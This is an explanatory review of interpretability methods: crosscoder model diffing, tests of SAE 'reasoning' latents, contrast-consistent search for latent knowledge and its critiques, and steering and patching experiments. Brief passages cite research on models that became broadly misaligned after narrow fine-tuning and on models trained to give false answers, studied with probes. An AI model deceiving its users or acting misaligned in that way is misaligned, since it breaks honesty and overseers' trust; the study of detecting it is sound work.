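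A fair comparison with the L1 crosscoder used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm, split into two halves by that norm. The top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. The top half is much larger than the set of 134 chat-only latents, so this result supports the ranking as a whole more than any one latent in it. In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the highest relative norm did no better than those with the lowest. When the same latents were ranked by latent scaling instead, the halves did differ, and the better half came close to the BatchTopK result. The L1 crosscoder had found real differences between the models, but its norms couldn't distinguish them from the artifacts.

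Much of the difference was in neither dictionary. Over full responses, adding all the latents closed 59% of the gap, and adding the crosscoder's reconstruction error closed slightly more.

### Concepts that survived

The surviving latents are easy to interpret. One is active when the user states something false. Another is active on questions about the model's own experiences. Its activation reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on "When are people scared?" A third latent is active when the model lacks the information to answer, such as when it is asked for the current gold price, but not when it is asked what determines the price. Several relate to refusals, with different triggers such as harmful instructions and stereotypes.

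The false-information latent's base direction is about 14% as long as its chat direction. The latent passes easily on its error ratio, which is close to zero, but less easily on its reconstruction ratio, which is 0.33, higher than for most of the 134. This means that on the tokens where the latent is active, the base model's reconstruction contains about a third as much of this direction as the chat model's. That could be accidental overlap with other features, or a weaker or less frequent version of the same concept. The latent for personal questions has a reconstruction ratio of 0.43, among the highest. A second latent for false information has a lower reconstruction ratio, 0.22, but almost half of its activity is on the special tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

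About 40% of the chat-only latents activate mainly on such markers. Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on the markers and the base model's everywhere else, which closed at least as much of the gap as the top half of the latents did. Fine-tuning may therefore partly train the model to gather information about the request at these tokens, and that information need not be new.

### An old concept in new situations

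Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a concept that the model learned in chat-tuning from an existing one that is now active in different places. In the decoupling example, even the faithful dictionary has a chat-only latent, for the 20 tokens on which only the chat model has the concept. The base model's activations don't contain the concept on those tokens, so both ratios are zero and the latent passes. But the base model has the same concept, in the same direction, on 100 other tokens. A low ratio therefore shows only that the base model doesn't have the concept where the latent is active.

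The check on outputs has the same weakness. If the chat model has started using an old concept in new places, adding the concept to the base model's activations in those places will also bring the base model's outputs closer to the chat model's.

This does seem to happen. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only latent with almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60% of the pairs, the two latents were active mostly in different contexts, and in some they were almost never strongly active together. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues planted features that both models shared but that were active independently in each, and the crosscoder represented them as exclusive to one model or the other. This also reproduced the symmetry they had seen between real models.

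None of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents closely matched the direction of a shared or base-only latent. This is some evidence that the surviving latents aren't copies of old ones, but the base model could still have the concept in a direction that the dictionary doesn't include, especially if the model rarely uses that concept.

### Looking for the concept in the base model

Several later methods describe more precisely what fine-tuning changed, but they don't always settle whether a concept is new. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) left one part of each layer of a base model unchanged and trained sparse latents to supply what fine-tuning for reasoning had added to that part's output. Every latent therefore reflects a change in computation. Only about 8% of the latents related directly to reasoning, and 2.4% accounted for the model's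 tendency to write words like "wait". Hu and colleagues note that the texts activating a latent show where the new computation happens, but not whether the concept behind it was already in the base model.

Barez and colleagues describe a way to separate the effect of new data from that of new weights. The analyst starts with an SAE trained on the base model and continues training it in three stages, using activations from the base model on the fine-tuning data, then from the fine-tuned model on the original data, and finally from the fine-tuned model on the fine-tuning data. A feature that appears only in the last stage is probably a result of fine-tuning. If it already appears when the base model processes the fine-tuning data, the new data is enough to explain it. However, an old concept that the new weights activate only on the new data could also first appear in the last stage.

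A more direct approach is to add the candidate's direction to the base model's activations. If this makes the base model behave like the fine-tuned one, the base model could already respond to the concept, and fine-tuning may only have made it active more often. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong et al., 2026) includes this test. It also cites earlier evidence that, in models that became broadly misaligned after narrow training, the directions that control the behaviour exist in both the base and fine-tuned versions. Its crosscoder has an extra loss term for the difference between the two models' activations, because Kassem and colleagues found that ordinary crosscoders, including BatchTopK ones, miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes.

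For the false-information latent, an analyst could also run the base model on a wide range of text, including arguments, fact-checks and corrections, and measure its activations along the chat direction. If the highest values fall on false statements, and random directions or directions from unrelated latents don't show the same pattern, the model probably had the concept before chat-tuning. This would not be surprising, because the base model's training data contains many examples of people telling each other that they are wrong.

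Comparing models that don't share a common ancestor takes an extra step. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama and Qwen models using a crosscoder that reserves some latents for each model and fixes their directions in the other at zero. Because the design sets those directions to zero, their absence isn't evidence that the other model lacks the concept. On planted features, the crosscoder found more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally also more false ones. To test exclusivity independently, they fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then added the original direction to the first model and the translated one to the second, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. Similar effects count against exclusivity, but different effects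 could mean either that the second model lacks the concept or just that the map translated the direction badly.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* tries to separate new abilities from new uses of old ones. It compares nine pairs of base models and "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. A small SAE sorted each thinking model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, the researchers trained a direction that pushed the base model towards the thinking model's next token. The base model then wrote the answers, and the researchers added a direction only where the two models predicted different next tokens, using the thinking model's activations to choose the direction. If the base model can already perform the steps and lacks only the timing, this hybrid should do nearly as well as the thinking model.

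On mathematics problems, the hybrid closed about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while changing only about 5 to 12% of tokens. It closed about 11% for models trained to imitate another model's written reasoning. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while imitation teaches it new ones.

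The first conclusion has better support than the second. The 76% may somewhat overstate the base model's ability, because the thinking model chose where to intervene and its outputs helped to train the directions. But there were so few directions that the base model must have supplied much of the ability. The 11% could mean that imitation taught the models new steps, or that the base models already had the steps but a single direction for each wasn't enough to produce them. The hybrid recovered almost nothing for the two smallest imitation-trained models and about 15 to 20% for the two largest, so at least some of what looks new in a small model may already be present in a larger one.

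## Testing the description with counterexamples

The latent for false information could be new to the chat model, appear in every rerun and affect the output, and still have the wrong description. It might respond to false statements, or to the confident tone in which people repeat misconceptions. If false claims in the data usually have that tone, both descriptions will fit nearly every example. To decide between them, an analyst needs texts that fit only one of them, such as a hesitant falsehood or a confident truth.

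### Turning a description into a prediction

1. Write down what the description predicts: which texts should activate the latent, on which tokens and how strongly.
2. Write at least one rival description that fits the same examples.
3. Look for false negatives (texts that fit the description but leave the latent inactive) and false positives (texts that don't fit but activate it). The best places to look are where the rivals disagree.
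4. Ask someone who can't see the activations to decide whether each text fits the description.
5. If the description fails, revise it and test the new version on fresh texts.

A good auto-interpretation score on ordinary text doesn't replace a search for counterexamples. Suppose a latent detects the word "wait", and someone describes it as "reasoning". The test set has 500 reasoning texts, 90% of which contain "wait", and 500 other texts, 2% of which do. The description predicts the latent's activity correctly on 940 of the 1,000 texts. It is wrong on all reasoning texts without the word and all other texts with it, but the test set has only 60 of these.

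A false negative can come from absorption, as with "starts with S" and "short", as well as from a wrong description. If one narrow latent is active on all the exceptions, and the model's activations there project as strongly onto the candidate's direction as they do elsewhere, the error probably comes from the dictionary and the description may be right.

### Why the strongest examples mislead

People usually describe a neuron or latent by reading the texts that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, using sentences from four collections. The top sentences from Quora asked what songs mean, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Anyone who used only one of these collections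 would have had a clear description and no reason to doubt it.

Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were top examples or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the random selections. Neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

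Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings have similar activations, so the ten that score highest along any direction often resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Each dataset also occupies its own region of the space, so the highest-scoring sentences form a different group of neighbours in each one. The annotators contributed too, since some found patterns far more readily than others.

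Some directions did have a stable meaning. In any one collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily along the neuron for 23 to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but almost none would by chance. Steady trends were therefore more than ten times as common in a single collection as across all four.

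These results are for whole-sentence activations in an old model. SAE latents are inactive on most text, which narrows down what they could mean, but their top examples still come from whatever text the analyst used.

### Latents that seemed to represent reasoning

Several studies have reported SAE latents for reasoning, which they found by comparing step-by-step solutions with other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) selected candidates in the same way and then tried to refute the description. They took 1,000 texts from collections of worked reasoning and 1,000 from ordinary web pages, cut each to 64 tokens, and recorded each latent's highest strength in each text. They ranked the latents by Cohen's $d$, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

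$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar a_{\text{other}}}{s} .$$

The top 100 latents became the candidates for that configuration, where a configuration is one combination of model, layer, reasoning collection and ranking method. There were 22 configurations, 14 of them in the main experiment. In those 14, the candidates' average $d$ was between 0.68 and 1.04, so they separated the two kinds of text. But worked solutions also use different words from web pages, with a lot of "wait", "let" and "first".

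To test for this, Ma and colleagues found the tokens on which each candidate was most active and inserted a few of them into web text, usually three in a text of 64 tokens. They tried eight ways of inserting them, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, and using two- or three-token phrases. They then recomputed $d$ between the altered and unaltered web text and classified each candidate by its largest effect. The third column below converts $d$ into a probability, assuming that strengths follow bell curves of equal width.

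| Class | Effect size $d$ | Chance that an altered text activates the latent more than an unaltered one | Share of candidates in the main configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | at least 71% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | below 56% | 10–55% |

The paper's main result is that inserted tokens triggered 45% to 90% of the candidates in the 14 main configurations. The range over all 22 configurations is 43% to 96%. The main result counts all of the first three classes, although an effect of 0.2 is small. If only large effects count, the range is 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in the two Gemma 2 models.

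Compared with real reasoning text, the effect of the inserted tokens can look large by the mean and modest by the median. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidates' mean strength was 417 on web text, 550 after insertion and 558 on reasoning text, so a few tokens closed nearly the whole gap. The medians were 26, 69 and 144, so by that measure the tokens closed just over a third of it. The baseline texts had nothing inserted, so part of the effect could come from disrupting the text. Inserting random tokens would have measured that part.

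Ma and colleagues ran a second test on the context-dependent candidates. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each latent's top tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and asked what pattern the latent might detect. Gemini then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the activating texts. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of its highest strength on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the latent at less than 5% of that strength. The process ran for up to ten rounds, stopping early once it had found three false positives and three false negatives. Gemini then weighed all the evidence and gave a verdict.

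None of the 248 latents tested in the main configurations met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, and none did in the other eight configurations. One latent was active on passages that split a calculation into steps. It was also active on advice about packing china that included "I need to wrap the plates separately", but inactive on a plain restatement of the same calculations.

### Why sparsity might keep the cue and drop the rest

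Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this. They model an activation from reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g .$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue such as "wait", which is the same in every reasoning text. The vector $g$ represents everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. It is a random mixture of $k-1$ other directions, with an average squared length of 1. All $k$ directions are perpendicular, and the dictionary already contains every one of them. The strengths $z_i$ are those that minimise

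$$\Big\|h - \sum_i z_i v_i\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

Because the directions are perpendicular, we can solve for each strength separately. The penalty moves each strength toward zero by $\lambda/2$, and any strength smaller than $\lambda/2$ becomes exactly zero.

Let $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, so the cut-off is 0.25. The cue has a strength of 1 and keeps 0.75 of it. If the varied content is spread over 4 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.5, and about 42% of the total squared strength survives. If the same content is spread over 100 directions, each has a typical strength of 0.1, and only about 0.2% survives. The theorem says that the surviving share is at most

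$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $k$ grows. A similar limit holds for TopK. With ten active latents and content spread over 1,000 directions, no more than about 17% survives on average.

This differs from absorption, because no feature here is a special case of another, and the dictionary is perfect from the start. But the result assumes that reasoning has no stable direction of its own. If a model had one direction for drawing a conclusion, present in every piece of reasoning, the penalty would keep it, just as it keeps "wait". The theorem therefore shows that sparsity removes whatever is thinly spread, but it doesn't show whether reasoning is thinly spread in real models. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, which seems appropriate.

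### Were the criteria too strict?

To count as genuine, a latent had to be active on reasoning, stay inactive on other text that contained phrases typical of reasoning, and stay active under any paraphrase that preserved the reasoning. Some of the published counterexamples are fair tests of this. One removed the phrase "I need to" from a subtraction problem about stickers. The text was still a subtraction problem, but the latent that had responded to the original became inactive.

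Other counterexamples are more doubtful. Deciding to wrap the plates first and the cups next is making a plan, which many people would call reasoning. One paraphrase says that machine learning helps healthcare and lists some applications. It keeps the conclusions of the original passage but leaves out the reasoning behind them, so a latent for reasoning should be inactive on it. Counterexamples like these narrow the description, perhaps to "a first-person plan in steps", but they don't show that the latent detects only words.

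The stopping rule was also demanding. A latent that responded correctly to 90% of such texts would still have an 89% chance of producing at least three false positives in 50 attempts. But most latents failed much faster than the rule alone can explain. Three quarters of those in the paper's convergence figures needed no more than two rounds, so at least three in ten attempts of each kind produced a counterexample.

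A test that nothing passes also needs a positive control. The analyst could run the same procedure on a latent with a well-established description, such as the Arabic script latent. If that latent failed too, the criteria might be too strict for any latent to meet. The study doesn't report such a control, so its finding that nothing passed is less informative than it looks.

Another reply is that the models do represent reasoning, but across many latents or in some non-linear form. Ma and colleagues accept that their results can't rule this out, and their theorem makes it more plausible. But it wouldn't justify calling a single latent a reasoning feature. To test the distributed version, one could train a classifier on many latents together and run it on the same counterexamples. If the classifier also labels packing instructions as reasoning and misses the paraphrases, using more latents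 hasn't solved the problem.

### A search for what a model knows

Counterexamples have also narrowed a more ambitious description, "what the model knows". Models sometimes output things that their own activations seem to contradict, and people can't label facts they don't know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore used a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) to look for a truth direction without labels.

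CCS turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the final word alone doesn't separate them. A probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises the average of

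$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25. The loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one, and Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate.

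Across ten data sets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own adjusted answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Probes also worked on data sets they hadn't trained on. One trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% on other data sets, which is hard to explain if it had learned only something specific to reviews.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that the loss can't tell truth from anything else. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let $h$ be 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. Consider a probe with $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. The first term of the loss is

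$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 = 0 ,$$

and the second is also zero, because one of $h$ and $1-h$ is always zero. A probe for even-numbered questions therefore has a perfect score. They also proved that, with a small correction to the loss, any probe has an equivalent with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions by whatever property one likes.

The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute its output from real activations. Both texts in a pair have the same number of words, so the probe would need a direction that combines this property with the answer. The direction CCS finds in practice depends on which suitable one is most prominent, and the experiments tested that.

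Farquhar and colleagues added "Banana" to the end of a random half of their film-review prompts and "Shed" to the end of the rest. With the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, accuracy at classifying the reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%, which is chance. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy. Principal component analysis and clustering also found the word. A probe trained with labels could still classify the reviews, so the information had not been lost.

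In a more natural version, each prompt included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another version, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer when a text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while staying fairly accurate on other topics. But a model with further training to follow instructions was unaffected by the company prompt, and its probes followed Alice's explicit opinion only when she repeated it several times.

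Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their own description also has alternatives. The probe that seems to track Alice's opinion might only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end of the prompt matches the one Alice used.

### The case for the original method

Burns and colleagues called their analysis preliminary and listed conditions that CCS needs, including that the model evaluates whether the input is true. They also trained ten probes each time and kept the one with the lowest loss, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported every probe. Keeping the lowest-loss probe can remove badly trained probes, but it can't rule out a "Banana" probe whose loss is just as low. Burns has argued that a model should have only a few truth-like features, so people could check them one by one. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting internet text requires tracking what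 many different groups believe.

One of the original robustness tests of CCS is weaker than it first appears. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The LessWrong post *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* points out that the misleading prompts did little harm to the other five models tested, so those models gave little chance to test robustness. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2023) gives the method better support. It reports that in models trained to give false answers in some contexts, probes on the middle layers, including unsupervised ones, carried over well from truthful contexts to untruthful ones.

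Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, repeated the distractor experiments on other models and tried a repair. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel out the truth of the answer and leave what both texts share, such as an added word. They group the pairs by these averages and subtract the mean within each group. These are their accuracies for the model Mistral-7B:

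| Test | CCS | CCS with grouping | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, random word added | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Film reviews, Alice's opinion added | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| True and false claims, plain prompt | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| The same claims, "Professor Smith" prompt | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The random-word problem is therefore real, and grouping largely fixes it. Alice's opinion had a weaker effect than in the earlier study, and few of the Mistral probes followed it. Laurito and colleagues couldn't reproduce the result about companies on any of the three models they tried. As the last two rows show, accuracy rises when the prompt attributes the answers to a careful professor. Grouping therefore doesn't settle whether a probe detects the model's own knowledge or that of a character the model is simulating.

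Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, rewrote CCS as a problem with an exact solution, which performs about as well and doesn't depend on random starting values. But an exact solution can still be the wrong feature. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports that most of the unsupervised methods it tested still find the most prominent feature in the data, even when the prompt asks about another one. All of these results fit a description of the CCS direction as "a prominent difference between the two answers, often related to truth."

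### Building a set for a concept without a name

Truth and reasoning have names, so people can argue about whether a text is an example of either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs data with clear positive and negative cases. For an unfamiliar concept, the analyst has to build those cases, starting from the latent's activations.

Suppose a latent is active on certain passages in court judgments, product reviews and emails of apology. Nobody has a word for what they share. The best attempt so far is "the writer grants a point and then rejects its importance", and many of the passages contain the word "admittedly". The analyst can write four versions of each passage that are as alike as possible otherwise:

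| Writer grants and rejects a point | Contains "admittedly" | Prediction if the latent tracks the argument | Prediction if it tracks the word | Prediction if it needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Active | Active | Active |
| Yes | No | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| No | Yes | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| No | No | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

If there is no suspect word, the analyst can take an activating passage and replace one phrase at a time until the latent becomes inactive. The phrases whose replacement changes the latent's activation suggest which rival descriptions to test.

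Paraphrasing lets the analyst test for cues they haven't thought of, but it needs two safeguards. People who can't see the activations should confirm that each paraphrase still fits the description, which would have caught the healthcare example. The analyst should also run the same test on a few latents with well-established descriptions. If those become inactive on 20% of their paraphrases, a rate of 25% for the candidate is no reason to reject its description.

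The third part of the set comes from domains not used to write the description. The analyst might write the description from the judgments and reviews, then test it, without changing the wording, on poetry, comments in computer code and text in another language. This can eliminate candidates early. Ma and colleagues selected 100 reasoning latents from each of two reasoning collections, and in the Gemma 3 models the two lists shared only 11 to 32 latents. The comparison showed, before any tokens were inserted, that most of the candidates depended on the choice of collection.

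If the analyst can't write even a rough description, examples can replace it. The analyst shows several judges 20 passages that activate the latent and 20 similar ones that don't, then asks them to sort new passages into the two groups. The new passages should include the matched pairs, paraphrases and text from unfamiliar domains. If the judges agree with one another but their sorting doesn't match the latent's activations, they have probably picked up on a cue that only accompanies what the latent detects. If the judges disagree with one another, the examples haven't conveyed a definite concept.

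The analyst should fix this set before looking at the results and keep it separate from any open-ended search for failures. A search that continues until it succeeds can show that counterexamples exist but not how common they are, which a fixed set can measure. As with reruns, 59 successes out of 59 put the failure rate below 5%, with 95% confidence. If the description fails and the analyst revises it, the next test needs new texts because the revision was based on the old ones.

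## Changing the candidate feature and watching the output

Counterexamples test a description of when a latent is active. The description can pass all of them even if no later layer uses the latent. To test whether any later layer does, an analyst has to change the latent's activation during a run and see what happens to the output.

Such interventions can separate cases that look identical in the activations. In the first section, two sets of directions rebuilt the same three activations, and the next layer used the first number to choose a capital letter and the second to choose a closing bracket. Adding 5 times (1, 0), from set A, raises only the first number, so only the letter can change. Adding 5 times (0.8, 0.6), from set B, raises the numbers by 4 and 3, so both the letter and the bracket can change. In the model whose next layer uses the amounts in set B, adding the set B direction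 could change only one of the two outputs, while adding the set A direction could change both.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Let $v$ be the candidate's direction, with length one, and let $x$ be an activation. The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ extends along $v$.

| Intervention | New activation | What a clear effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Removing (ablation) | $x - (v \cdot x)\,v$ | The behaviour depends on this direction |
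| Adding (steering) | $x + \alpha v$ | Later layers can respond to this direction |
| Swapping (patching) from input A into input B | $x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v$ | The difference between the inputs along this direction is enough to change the output |

A typical patching experiment runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then replaces the candidate direction's value in the second run with its value from the first. If the model then answers "Paris" to the second prompt, the direction seems to carry the location. The patched value comes from a real input, whereas steering can use any value.

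For an SAE latent, one formula covers all three. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set the latent's strength to a chosen value $a$, rebuild the activation and add back the original reconstruction error. This is equivalent to

$$x' = x + \big(a - f_i(x)\big)\, d_i .$$

Setting $a$ to 0 removes the latent, setting it to a large value steers the model with the latent, and setting it to the latent's strength on another input patches the latent. Leaving out the error term would change the output even if the latent were unchanged, because the reconstruction is imperfect.

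Setting a latent to zero and removing its direction from the activation can give different results. For example, on the word "short", absorption leaves the "starts with S" latent inactive, so setting it to zero does nothing. The activation still contains the spelling information, and taking out the direction would remove some of it.

Zero is also not always a neutral value. Suppose the activations' component along $v$ is between 9 and 11 for any normal text. Setting that component to zero moves the activations much further than normal text does, and the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept. Replacing it with its average, 10, moves them by at most 1.

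### What to compare the effect with

A large enough push in almost any direction will change the output, so the effect needs a baseline. The usual baseline is a push of the same size in a random direction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) matches the size of the random push to the real one at every position in the text. It also measures the activations at later layers to see whether they keep the pushed value or return to the original one. If the candidate has a larger effect than all 99 random directions tested, the p-value is 0.01, by the same formula as for random models.

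Pushing the candidate and a random direction by the same amount isn't always a fair comparison. Suppose that on ordinary text, activations have a standard deviation of 10 along the candidate and 0.5 along a random direction. A push of 5 is then half a standard deviation for the candidate but ten for the random direction, which takes the activation far outside its normal range. A second set of controls should therefore vary about as much as the candidate does on ordinary text. These can be other latents that are active about as often and as strongly, or differences between activations on pairs of unrelated texts. The analyst pushes each control by the same number of standard deviations as the candidate.

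The strength of the steering should vary too. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) computed a steering direction from half of its 100 items and tested it on the other half, using different strengths, both positive and negative. It also ran the procedure at zero strength, where any change must come from the software and not from the direction.

If changing a latent doesn't affect the output, that only rules out an effect at the doses tested. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) first discarded latents that barely affected the output at a reference dose, then looked for the dose at which each remaining latent took effect. In one model, 2.7% of latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 still hadn't taken effect at the highest dose. Those latents shouldn't be recorded as having no effect, since a higher dose might have produced one. But an effect that appears only far above a latent's natural strength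 is weak evidence that the model uses that latent.

The analyst should also measure behaviour that the concept should not affect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering, found that stronger steering steadily reduced how well the model followed its instructions, whichever steering method was used. A baseball latent that makes a model mention baseball while still answering the question is better evidence of a real concept than one that makes it repeat "baseball" over and over.

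### A patch that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can mislead, even though it looks like the safest of the three interventions because it uses amounts that really occur.

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $(u, w)$. Coordinate $u$ is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read $w$, and would produce the concept's usual output if $w$ rose to 1, but $w$ is 0 on every input. Patching $u$ alone does nothing because no later layer reads it, and patching $w$ alone does nothing because $w$ is 0 on both inputs.

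Now take the normalised sum of the two, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, and patch from an input with the concept, $(1, 0)$, into one without it, $(-1, 0)$. The inputs reach $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$ along $v$, a difference of $\sqrt{2}$, so the new activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1) .$$

Coordinate $w$ is now 1, and the output changes as if the concept were present. The patch has moved information from $u$ into $w$, which never happens in the unpatched model.

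The other interventions don't expose the mistake. Adding $v$ raises $w$. Removing $v$ from $(1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, -0.5)$, which also changes $w$. So a direction can pass all three tests even though the model doesn't use the concept this way.

Real networks can have many directions that don't affect the output. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer (a block that processes one position at a time) computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the hidden space, have no effect on anything later.

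Makelov and colleagues looked for the problem in a task where a sentence names two people, such as Mary and John, and then has John give something away. The model should predict Mary, the name that isn't repeated, as the recipient. Earlier work had shown that the model relies on the order of the two names, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They trained one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds. Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.

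| What they patched | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that later steps read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part of it that they don't read | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(For the residual stream, "read" means read by the three attention heads that do most of the work in this task, so the split is approximate.)

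Removing the unread part eliminates most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly helps the model. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The researchers also calculated, without any patching, the direction to which the three attention heads are most sensitive. Its cosine similarity with the residual stream direction is 0.78, whereas the similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.03.

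When researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones, they could still find a direction inside it, and patching that direction had an even stronger effect. The layer therefore doesn't need to have learned anything for the patch to work.

### The reply and what remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good explanations. They use a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the signal. When they remove the part of that unit's direction that doesn't affect the output, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$ remains. If $x$ is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, patching the third unit raises the output to 5, while patching along the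 remainder raises it only to 1.8, so the correct direction keeps just 20% of its effect.

That figure depends on leaving the remainder shorter than one, although the patching formula assumes a direction of length one. When the remainder is rescaled to length one, the patch turns $(1, 0, 1)$ into $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$, and the output is 5, which is the full effect. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the correct direction look worse, but in this example it makes the direction look better.

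This doesn't fix the test in the toy network, because the misleading direction, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also passes. The network has only one output, which depends on only one direction, so the two candidates leave the same remainder. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so different directions can leave different remainders, which makes the test more informative.

Their other objections concern the evidence from real models. The MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that log-odds can make a trivial change look large, since a fall in probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 counts as a 50% reduction. Makelov and colleagues argue that one component often supplies only part of a signal, and that three components with this effect would change the answer. The change here wasn't trivial, since the 46.7% reduction in log-odds lowered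 the model's preference for the correct name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6 to 1.

The objection is stronger for a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. The researchers trained a direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so it might encode only "give this answer". In the experiment with names, they tested on new names and sentences.

The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They also accept that directions like the misleading one are common, but regard them as facts about how networks represent information. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel out, but consider this less likely, partly because random weights produce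 the same effect. They also admit that they treat layers as meaningful units, and that rotating the toy network's hidden space makes the misleading direction look like the natural one.

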